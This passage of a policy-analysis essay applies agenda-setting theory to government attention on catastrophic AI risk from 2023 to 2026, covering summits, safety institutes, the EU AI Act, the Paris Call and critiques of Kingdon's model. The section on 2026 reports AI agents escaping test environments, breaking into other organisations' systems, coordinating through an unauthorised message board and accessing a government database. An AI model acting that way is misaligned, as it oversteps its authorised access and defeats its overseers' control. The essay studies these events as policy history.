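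Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These generally affect a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. A catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to keep reminding people of it, and many people benefit from AI. The third condition fits less well because companies keep releasing AI products that people enjoy talking about, though those people may not be thinking about catastrophe.

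*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of Downs's account on the US government. Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which a federal organisation was created, replaced or abolished. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes. In the five areas where they reported a comparison, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it. This supports Downs's claim that a problem does not return to its earlier obscurity.

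Governments more often replaced organisations after a peak than left them alone. In commerce, replacements made up 38 per cent of the changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. In 1975 Congress also replaced the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency Downs used as his example of persistence, and it abolished the successor in 1981.

These findings are only a rough guide to AI. For defence and international affairs, the period before the peak covers only 1933 to 1939. Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that a reorganisation can leave policy unchanged, and counting by decade cannot show whether interest lasted two years or eight. The findings still suggest looking for renamed and redirected bodies as well as closed ones.

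### What happens after a subject reaches the agenda

Kingdon's original model stops at agenda-setting, but Herweg and colleagues describe later work that extends it. In one version, getting a proposal onto the decision agenda opens a second window, called the "decision window", for decision coupling, the work of getting the proposal adopted. Other scholars have applied the model to implementation, when officials put a policy into practice.

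The later stages can easily outlast the attention that started them. After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 but left regulators to write many of the detailed rules. That took years, and bank lobbyists had more reason than the public to follow the process. The EU's AI Act was in a similar position in December 2023. Negotiators had agreed on rules for the most powerful models, but someone still had to work out what companies must do to comply, and then enforce it.

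### What can keep an issue alive

A permanent body is probably the most reliable protection against fading attention. Peters and Hogwood point out that its staff have the problem as their main concern and some means of defending their work. Once the body exists, nobody has to persuade the government again that the subject is its business. The people a programme serves may also object if a minister tries to close it.

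Regular meetings help keep attention on an issue because officials have to prepare for them, whatever is in the news. Budgets and programmes that come up for renewal have a similar effect. But a summit series with no secretariat depends on each host, who can choose another subject.

Indicators can bring a problem back to people's attention without a disaster. *How to set the agenda for hepatitis C* quotes Kingdon's observation that advocates devote great effort to "constructing an indicator and getting others to agree to its worth". The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley could partly serve as such an indicator for AI if governments accepted its findings and it used the same measures each time.

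Funding can turn experts who agree about a danger into a constituency for a particular policy. By late 2023, safety testing had paid staff, partner organisations and a budget, none of which it had in 2021. Repeated events also help to sustain attention, though people can get used to them, and a tenth impressive chatbot is unlikely to alarm anyone as much as the first.

AI risk had some of each at the end of 2023, but most of it was fragile. Even the British institute's long-term funding was conditional.

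### What earlier crises suggest

In their March 2026 paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. They name four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to lasting change:

- how people frame the event
- whether somebody has enough authority to act quickly, and others accept that authority as legitimate
- whether laws, forums or emergency procedures already exist for turning decisions into action
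- whether the main participants have enough reason to keep the reforms afterwards.

The paper compares three crises, which the researchers chose partly because the responses were so different.

| Crisis | What helped or hindered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | All major economies suffered; central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital |
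| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Britain had a credible new cyber security centre; no international body had jurisdiction | Reforms in Britain, but very little new international governance |
| COVID-19 | Governments disputed its origins and put their own supplies first; the World Health Organization was weak | Little lasting international machinery |

The financial crisis was the most productive of the three because governments could use institutions they already had. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis and the lack of preparation for it, but had little say in the new rules.

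WannaCry was malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Because the problem was narrow and technical, experts could deal with much of it informally. Wilkinson and colleagues also say the attack clarified what states may not do in cyberspace, but the UN norms they refer to date from 2015, before the attack, so it can only have reinforced them.

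COVID-19 is a warning that a crisis's severity may not be enough to make governments cooperate. It killed millions of people and affected every country, yet governments mostly improvised their own responses.

The comparison is useful, but three cases cannot establish which conditions matter. The researchers also drew their conditions from the same crises they use them to explain. Their claim that people understood how financial contagion worked seems overstated, since banks stopped lending to one another in 2008 partly because they could not tell who was holding the losses.

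If the conditions are roughly correct, the type of AI crisis would matter as much as its size. A failure that froze financial markets everywhere would give all the major powers a reason to cooperate. After an AI-assisted biological attack, governments might argue about who was responsible, as they did over COVID-19. If an accident involved one American company's model, Beijing could blame Washington and continue its own programme.

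### Preparing for the next window

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare treaty texts that they can adopt quickly in a crisis. They cite as a precedent the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration. American officials had a draft ready years before enough governments would support it. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend formal crisis roles for AI safety institutes, agreed limits on unacceptable risks, and private channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.

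A ready-made treaty is hard to prepare because it needs prior agreement on its main obligations and how to enforce them, and the same paper explains why the United States and China cannot agree on such things. The researchers answer that drafting is easier than signing, because negotiators can leave the hardest commitments until later. That may be true of technical language and reporting procedures, but it is harder to believe of inspections.

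*The Pre-Positioning Problem* (Sherman, 2026) similarly argues that advocates in the United States should write short, credible proposals and get to know congressional staff before a crisis, because afterwards legislators turn to texts they have already seen and people they already trust. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test, with three examples. After the September 2001 attacks, surveillance proposals that had lacked support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. The 2008 bank rescue was based on a Treasury plan from before the worst of the crisis.

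The last example is more complicated than Sherman suggests. Treasury officials wrote a contingency plan in April 2008, but the three-page bill dates from that September. Congress greatly expanded the bill, and the Treasury soon put money directly into banks instead of buying their bad assets, as it had first proposed. Preparation still gave officials a useful starting point.

Sherman points out that all three proposals also came from inside government. Outside advocates may therefore need years of contact with officials before anyone calls them, and they will be competing with the more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI that Sherman counts.

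### Is policy made in a crisis any good?

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises "have not reliably produced good governance". The replacement of British school exams in 2020 shows what can go wrong. When schools closed that March, ministers had weeks to find another way of awarding grades. According to *COVID-19 and the second exams fiasco across the UK*, they saw only two feasible options, trusting teachers' assessments or adjusting them with an algorithm. All four UK governments chose the algorithm, defended it, and then abandoned it within days in August. An earlier article on the same case, *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK*, uses the multiple streams model to explain how two quick responses could both fail to resolve the problem.

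A hurried AI law could go wrong in similar ways. Legislators might ban whatever caused the last accident, or give a regulator a test that does not detect dangerous models. This is a strong reason to prepare proposals, but prepared proposals can also be bad. A crisis helps anyone who has a proposal ready, including people who wanted it for other reasons. The PATRIOT Act's surveillance measures were ready in advance, and critics have argued ever since that they went too far.

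### Five predictions for the years after 2023

If the model is right, attention should fall when little new has happened and return soon after an identifiable event or change of leader. The model would be useless here without this requirement about timing, because any outcome could confirm it. Somebody could explain any fall in attention as a policy window closing and any rise as a new one opening.

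1. **Leaders' attention will fall after the first summits.** They can point to what they have done, and the costs of doing more will become clearer. It would count against this if heads of government kept attending, and gave catastrophic risk as much space in their agreed texts two years after Bletchley, with no new event to explain it.

2. **The new bodies will outlast the attention, but governments will change them.** Renaming, merging and new priorities are more likely than closure. It would count against this if most of the institutes closed without a replacement by the end of 2026, or carried on with the same purposes as in 2023.

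3. **The sharpest changes of direction will follow changes of government.** A new leader may want more action or less, but policies that rest on one leader's authority should be easier to reverse than laws. It would count against this if new governments mostly kept their predecessors' policies, or if the biggest reversals came from leaders who had been in office throughout.

4. **New, visible capabilities will bring the issue back.** Officials and the public have to be able to see what a system can do and why it might be dangerous, so a better score on a technical test would not be enough. Attention should return within months, along with proposals that advocates had already developed. It would count against this if several such demonstrations made no difference to what governments discussed, or if attention revived without one.

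5. **Governments will mention the risk and meet about it much more readily than they accept joint duties.** Rival powers have to consent to a binding agreement, and in 2023 they had neither a text ready nor much reason to trust one another. It would count against this if the United States and China accepted limits that each could check, without a serious AI disaster first.

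## Has attention to catastrophic AI risk lasted since 2023?

Attention to catastrophic AI risk faded after 2023 and then came back. Governments kept meeting about AI, and more of them joined over time, but by early 2025 the texts they agreed on barely mentioned catastrophe. The subject returned in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

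Three more summits followed Bletchley, each with a different host and a different title.

| Summit | Title | Who signed the main text | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries | United States, Britain |
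| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | None among the leading AI powers |

South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda of the Seoul summit and held the leaders' session by video. But ministers there were more specific about extreme risks than governments had been at Bletchley. They promised to work out thresholds beyond which an AI system would pose a severe risk, for example by helping somebody make chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, promised to publish their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Nobody could enforce the companies' promises. China's government took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

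By the Paris summit, nine months after Seoul, attention had shifted from safety towards investment. Emmanuel Macron used the summit to attract investors and announced €109 billion for AI in France. The signatories of the main statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul but did not take it further. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government, which had started the summit series, complained that the statement was vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

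Three weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful model that was cheap to run. A similarly visible advance had alarmed officials in 2023. This time, most governments seem to have taken R1 as a sign that they could still catch up, or that somebody might catch up with them.

In New Delhi, India concentrated on giving poorer countries access to AI. The United States signed this time, and the signatories favoured voluntary, industry-led measures on security. AI companies made new commitments there too, but these were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

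Each summit's host chose its subject, and neither Macron nor Narendra Modi shared Rishi Sunak's interest in extreme risks. The guest list had also grown, and most of the newcomers use AI but do not build the largest models. They had more reason to worry about missing out on the technology than about a developer losing control of it.

### What happened to the institutions?

The bodies that governments set up in 2023 lasted better than the interest that produced them. In Britain, Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the AI Safety Institute after winning the July 2024 election. Days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime, cyber attacks and weapons rather than bias or freedom of speech. Despite the new name and priorities, the institute continued to study AI abilities that could lead to loss of control.

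American policy changed more. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order, which had required companies to report very large training runs. That June his administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers, but it also had to protect American companies from what the administration saw as burdensome foreign regulation.

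The international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, kept its name. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version before the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The team covered loss of control each time, regardless of the next summit host's priorities.

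The UN created two permanent bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. Its members called for both in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, which António Guterres had proposed in 2021, and the General Assembly set them up in August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Of the 1,534 written submissions from organisations and individuals, only about 7 per cent raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1 per cent referred explicitly to extinction or a comparable disaster. The Dialogue gives AI a standing place at the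 UN, but catastrophic risk has to compete with other AI issues for time within it.

### Which duties are binding?

The EU has gone furthest. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which has them assess four kinds of systemic risk, including loss of control. Because 27 governments have accepted this joint duty, it is the clearest example so far of a decision rather than a mention or a meeting, though it depended on the EU's unusual power to make law for its members. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, thinks that major updates will be harder now that the EU has enacted its AI Act. That could protect the rules on catastrophic risk from changes in political support, but could also make them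 slow to adapt.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's governor vetoed an ambitious safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Governments have also signed a binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention of September 2024, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

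### Was the 2023 window too small?

Before most of these reversals, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) concluded that the policy window "was too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, wrote it in December 2024, when SB 1047 had failed, Trump had just won the election, and the French government seemed intent on obstructing safety policy. He counted Britain as an exception because Labour had mostly kept its predecessors' commitments.

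He attributes this to advocates trying to regulate systems that did not yet exist. Such rules create paperwork and delay immediately, while their benefits come later and nobody notices a disaster that doesn't happen. Advocates also had to describe the danger vividly to get attention. Some officials came to believe that AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent threat than the evidence supported, and the advocates lost credibility when better evidence appeared. Meanwhile, their opponents got to know one another and learned which arguments worked.

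Leicht would have focused on building and protecting institutions like the safety institutes during the first window, because they met much less resistance than regulation did. Those institutions could then have used their credibility when the next window opened. He also expected that AI would cause some medium-sized harms before very large ones, and that the smaller harms would raise awareness without much help from advocates.

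Much of Leicht's argument has held up. Trump revoked Biden's executive order seven weeks after the article appeared, and most of the institutions survived. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a more modest campaign would have provoked less opposition. Trump had promised during the election to repeal the order, and would probably have done so whatever advocates had asked for in California. The AI Act, whose reach Leicht doubted, is also still in force. If European advocates had followed his advice and left regulation for later, there might now be no binding international rules on loss of control.

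### What brought the issue back in 2026?

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Ministers noticed mainly the threat to cyber security. G7 ministers agreed a declaration on AI that year that included cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control.

The incidents that followed were harder to treat as an ordinary security problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, describes several:

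- In May, OpenAI's agents were involved in an attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software.
- In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environments in which the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took about 17,600 actions there over five days.
- Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

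The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) adds that the agents in the July case had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

These incidents fit Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event much better than the launch of ChatGPT did. They were sudden and harmed particular victims, although the harm was small and nobody died. They also needed less interpretation than a fluent chatbot, because a leading company had lost control of its own agents for five days and could say exactly what they had done. The case was still far from a catastrophe, and people who distrusted the companies could suspect a marketing stunt. According to Stanciuc, Bengio responded to that suspicion at the Security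 Council by saying that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

Several people then worked to turn the incidents into a public problem. The UN's scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio, published an account of the Hugging Face case as the General Assembly opened in September. The Center on International Cooperation notes that a few days earlier Guterres had named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He had not mentioned AI by name when he wrote about existential risks in 2021. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development that month, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to continue at full speed.

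American politics had changed too. Voters in both parties were objecting to new data centres near their homes, and midterm elections were due in November. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump met company heads on 29 September partly to address public fears of AI.

The timing also helped. The July break-in came about two months before the General Assembly's annual meetings, and France, which wanted to raise the subject, happened to hold the Security Council's presidency in September. If the break-in had happened in October, France would have had to wait much longer for an audience of that size.

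### What did governments and companies agree to?

Between September and November 2026, governments and companies held a series of meetings on the risks of advanced AI. Few of the meetings produced a commitment that anyone could show a signatory had broken.

| Date | Event | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Security Council briefing on frontier AI | Nothing |
| Late September | US–China agreement during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington | Setting up a channel for handling AI incidents |
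| 29 September | Accord between Trump and company heads | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Voluntary shutdown mechanisms, and shared work on testing and reporting |
| 23 November | Bridgetown summit in Barbados | Nothing; Guterres asks for a framework within a year |
| 24 November | Security Council debate on technology and conflict | Nothing |

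Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organised another debate in September 2025. But the 2026 briefing was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

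Many of the proposals were familiar. Bengio asked for licensing of frontier AI, which Altman had proposed to the US Senate in 2023. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman now wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and systems for reporting incidents quickly. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

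The American response limited what could come of this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump agreed to the incident channel with China but showed little enthusiasm for it. Rugaber and colleagues quote him as saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

Trump's own accord was with the companies. Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed it. They promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised them before. The text leaves open whether the steps will later become law. However,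 the accord is a domestic agreement, and counts as diplomacy only in the sense that most of the leading companies are American.

#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call is the most detailed international text of the three months. Its signatories name "model misalignment, including loss of control" among the risks they want to reduce. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the published list.

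The firmest commitment is the developers' promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This addresses the July incident fairly directly, because the agents had escaped during an internal test. The other commitments are worded more softly. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Companies must comply with rigorous safety standards, but each country's authorities decide what those are. The agreement sets no deadlines or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

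Still, France had hosted a summit in February 2025 at which safety was an afterthought, and Britain had refused to sign its statement. Twenty-one months later, both governments signed a text about evaluating and shutting down dangerous models.

#### Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN held their summit on 23 November. Officials had said that they planned no negotiated outcome. At the summit, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. He had already proposed the framework at the General Assembly in September, so only the deadline was new. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot test models themselves. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit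 to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems.

The summit's participants also backed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an initiative of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit's own Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. As at Bletchley, the organisers and many of the guests focused on different subjects.

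The next day, Guterres repeated his request in a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. He spent much of his speech on other dangers: AI in targeting and nuclear command, false information, and competition for minerals and energy. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he again called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed for 12 years.

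Guterres, the framework's main backer, leaves office at the end of December 2026, and governments had not chosen his successor at the time of the summit. The next Secretary-General may adopt the framework as a first initiative or prefer to start with something else.

### How much are leaders talking about it?

Counts of speeches at the UN General Assembly suggest a very large increase in attention to AI.

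| Year | Speakers raising AI |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 |
| 2022 | 5 |
| 2023 | More than 20, or 39, depending on who counted |
| 2026 | 128 of 194 |

In the UN General Assembly's 2026 general debate, more delegations raised AI than raised climate change or human rights, according to *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* (Shang, 2026), a report on the closing session. Gill gives a higher total, 135 leaders, presumably because he included other meetings that week.

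Different people compiled the figures using different definitions, but no plausible difference in method could account for the whole increase from five speakers to 128. The figures don't show whether attention dipped in 2024 and 2025, and they include speakers who mentioned AI for any reason, including hopes for development and fears of missing out. The UN reported that questions of control, accountability and fair access featured heavily in 2026, but only control has much to do with catastrophe.

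By mid-2026 about 40 sitting members of the US Congress, or 7 per cent, had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. But a member who mentioned the subject once in 2024 stays in the total, so the count would keep rising even if most of these members had lost interest.

The agreed texts are better evidence because diplomats argue over what goes into them. By that measure, concern about catastrophic risk was high at Bletchley and Seoul, very low in Paris and New Delhi, and high again in the Paris Call, though among fewer governments.

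### The same window or a second one?

It seems that the window that opened in 2023 closed between the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the Paris summit in February 2025, and that the incidents of summer 2026 opened another. Kingdon describes windows as brief, and a single window from 2023 to 2026 would have lasted more than three years. There were also two summits in a row with plenty of political interest in AI but almost none in catastrophe.

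The evidence for continuity concerns only the policy stream, which in Kingdon's model keeps going between windows. Bengio, Altman and Amodei were prominent in both years. The Security Council discussed AI every year, and specialists in the institutes kept working on the risk. The signatories of the Paris Call cite the Hiroshima process and the companies' Seoul commitments as foundations for their work. This continuity shows that people had something ready when attention returned, much as Leicht had hoped.

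The second window, like the first, seems to have opened in the problem stream. So far, the three streams have only partly coupled. Many governments now accept that there is a problem, and they have far better developed proposals for testing and incident reporting than in 2023. In the politics stream, these proposals have support from European governments, Japan, Canada and the UN's leadership, but not from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

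### How did the five predictions do?

1. **Leaders' attention will fall after the first summits: borne out.** Heads of government kept attending, and the Paris summit attracted more of them than Bletchley had. But they had largely dropped catastrophic risk from their agreed texts within 15 months. The prediction should have distinguished attention to AI, which grew, from attention to its worst risks.

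2. **The new bodies will outlast the attention, but governments will change them: borne out.** Britain and the United States both renamed and redirected their institutes, and the international network followed. This is the clearest success of the five, and it agrees with what Peters and Hogwood found in older American agencies.

3. **The sharpest changes of direction will follow changes of government: borne out, on thin evidence.** Trump's revocation of the executive order was the largest reversal of the period, and it removed a policy that rested on one president's authority while the EU's law survived. Labour's arrival in Britain changed much less. Macron, who was in office throughout, led the turn away from safety in 2025 and helped to lead the turn back. If he or Trump goes on to accept binding rules, this verdict may have to change.

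4. **New, visible capabilities will bring the issue back: borne out, but the wording was too broad.** Attention returned within about two months of the Hugging Face break-in, along with old proposals such as licensing. But DeepSeek's R1 turned governments towards competition, and Mythos turned them towards cyber security. An impressive system was not enough to revive concern about losing control. For that, officials had to see systems disobeying the people in charge of them.

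5. **Governments will mention the risk and meet about it much more readily than they accept joint duties: borne out.** The United States and China have agreed to talk when something goes wrong, and have accepted no limits that either could check. The EU's rules are a real exception to the general pattern, but its members are not rivals in the way that Washington and Beijing are.

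## Can the model be proved wrong, and do other theories explain the timing better?

All five predictions about the years after 2023 were more or less right, but that supports the model only if it also rules some outcomes out. After almost any success, a researcher can look back and find a problem that worried people, a proposal somebody had written and a politician who was willing to act, then call the moment when they met a policy window. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, quote an earlier warning that the model can become a "deus ex machina in ex-post argumentation". They also cite the political scientist Paul Sabatier's 2007 complaint that the model was hard to falsify because it had few explicit hypotheses and a fluid structure. The complaint was fair, although Sabatier had helped to develop a competing theory.

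### How loosely do researchers use the model?

In a review published in 2016, Michael Jones and colleagues collected 311 articles from 2000 to 2013 that made serious use of Kingdon's model. They coded each article's country, policy area and methods, and which of Kingdon's concepts it used, such as indicators, focusing events and policy windows. According to DeLeo and colleagues, Jones's team concluded that researchers shared a vocabulary but "do not all share the same definition of concepts". A later review of studies of the European Union found that each had defined the EU's politics stream differently.

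In the other review, Paul Cairney and Michael Jones asked what all these studies had added to knowledge. They pointed out that the model has a low barrier to entry, since anyone can apply the metaphor of streams to a case. Some other theories require a technical vocabulary or decades of coded documents. Herweg and colleagues cite both reviews as evidence that most researchers who use the model do not test its hypotheses.

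The model has become more popular since then. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard chapters on the model, but fewer than one in ten said in the abstract that they were applying it.

### What would count as a test?

DeLeo and colleagues wrote their 2024 guide, *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, to answer these criticisms. It collects the hypotheses scholars have derived from the model and explains how to measure its concepts. Two of its three authors had already worked on measurement with Nicole Herweg. Herweg and colleagues reduce the model to one core hypothesis: a change in the agenda becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the three streams are ready, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. They also specify what a researcher has to observe for each part. Applying their rules to Britain in 2023 gives mixed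 results.

| Part of the hypothesis | What a researcher must show | Britain in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem stream ready | Policymakers learned of a condition and accepted that it needed action | Yes, by late May |
| Policy stream ready | At least one proposal met the criteria for survival | Doubtful in June, yes by November |
| Politics stream ready | Somebody in an elected leadership position backed the proposal | Yes, Rishi Sunak |
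| Problem window | Policymakers thought the condition could cost them re-election | Probably not |
| Political window | A new government, a new minister or a change in public mood | Yes, from October 2022 |
| Policy entrepreneur | Somebody invested time, money or reputation | Yes, several people |

The rule for problem windows causes the most trouble. Herweg and colleagues illustrate it with the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder, who had promised to cut unemployment to a specific number and took up labour market reform six months before an election. There is good evidence that he feared losing. Nobody seems to have thought that catastrophic AI risk or a summit would decide whether Sunak won the next election. On a strict reading, Britain therefore had no problem window in 2023, although the order of events suggests that alarm about AI changed the government's behaviour. A researcher could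 relax the rule and ask only whether ministers considered the risk important. But the best evidence that they did is that they acted, and the window is supposed to explain why they acted.

The rule for political windows is too easy to satisfy. Replacing a single minister can count, so a window is open most of the time.

The policy stream also fits the model poorly. When Sunak announced the summit in June, he had little for governments to agree on, which should have made the announcement less likely under the core hypothesis. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* proposes an extension that allows for improvised solutions. This resolves the problem and may well describe how governments behave. But if the model allows governments to act with or without a prepared proposal, it is harder to think of a case that would count against it.

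Coupling is the hardest part of the model to observe. Herweg and colleagues admit that researchers have no agreed way of observing it and often treat it as a black box. Their example is a careful study of physical education in Alberta, which covers the coupling in one sentence, saying that a doctor who believed in exercise became the minister responsible and used the position to connect the solution with politics.

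### Looking for windows that nobody used

The core hypothesis is only that change becomes "more likely", so no single case can refute it. Testing it requires many windows, including those that closed without result. Herweg and colleagues say few researchers study these, but they praise Zahariadis's work on British Rail, which the government privatised in 1993. He examined six earlier windows between 1974 and 1992, four in the political stream and two in the problem stream. By comparing them with the eventual success, he could see how much depended on the entrepreneurs' position and strategy.

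A similar list of unused windows for AI might include AlphaGo's victory in 2016, the release of GPT-3 in 2020, Joe Biden's inauguration in 2021 and the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. R1 is the most interesting of these because the policy stream was much better prepared than in 2023. Governments had safety institutes, testing methods and a summit three weeks away, yet they did less about catastrophic risk than they had in 2023. A defender of the model can reply that nobody had persuaded governments to see R1 as a danger and that no leader at the Paris summit was pushing the subject. Both points are true, but the model requires three streams, a window and an entrepreneur, so anyone who knows that an attempt failed can find something that was missing.

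One remedy would be to have researchers rate each stream using only documents written before the outcome. It would be hard to find researchers who did not already know what happened at Bletchley, so it might be better to try the method on less famous technologies first.

### The same people in every stream

Critics of the model also doubt that its streams are independent. Herweg and colleagues use "independent" to mean that developments in one stream do not affect the other two. Catastrophic AI risk is a difficult case for this assumption because the same people and organisations issued warnings, made proposals and lobbied.

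Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give a good example. The Center for AI Safety published the statement on extinction in May 2023 and later helped to draft SB 1047, the California safety bill. Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement's warning to the European Parliament that September. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed it, led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley and in 2024 became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice. Within seven months of his company releasing ChatGPT, Sam Altman had signed the statement, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency and discussed voluntary measures with Sunak.

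Kingdon always accepted that participants move among the streams, so overlap between the people in them does not by itself disprove the model. Cairney and Zahariadis treat proposals separately because proposals develop slowly and often for some other purpose. Both reasons also hold for AI. The idea of measuring computing power and the design of Britain's taskforce both came before ChatGPT.

Influence between the streams is more damaging to Kingdon's model. Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology companies exert such influence. OpenAI fits this pattern because its product changed what people saw as a problem, and its consent helped make voluntary testing workable.

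The objection probably applies even more to China. Herweg and colleagues acknowledge that an autocrat can influence all three streams.

Their answer, that independence is only a conceptual device, works reasonably well for explaining timing. Following the proposals separately shows that many were older than the alarm of 2023, which is easy to miss in a history that begins with ChatGPT. The device is much less helpful for explaining why the result was voluntary, because an analyst who keeps the streams apart may overlook that the companies causing the concern also had to agree to the solution.

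Mukherjee and Howlett treat the amount of overlap as an empirical question. For AI, a researcher could measure it by listing the people who signed the warnings, those who wrote the main proposals and those who met ministers, then counting how many names appear on more than one list. If most of the influential people were on all three lists, it would be better to analyse them as a single network.

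### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out punctuated equilibrium theory in 1993. Like Kingdon, they start from the fact that governments can attend to only a few subjects at once. Because of this, and because institutions resist change, most policies stay much the same for years. Pressure builds until a subject suddenly gets a great deal of attention, often because people have started to describe it differently or have taken it to another institution. The theory concerns the general pattern of change and does not require identifying three streams.

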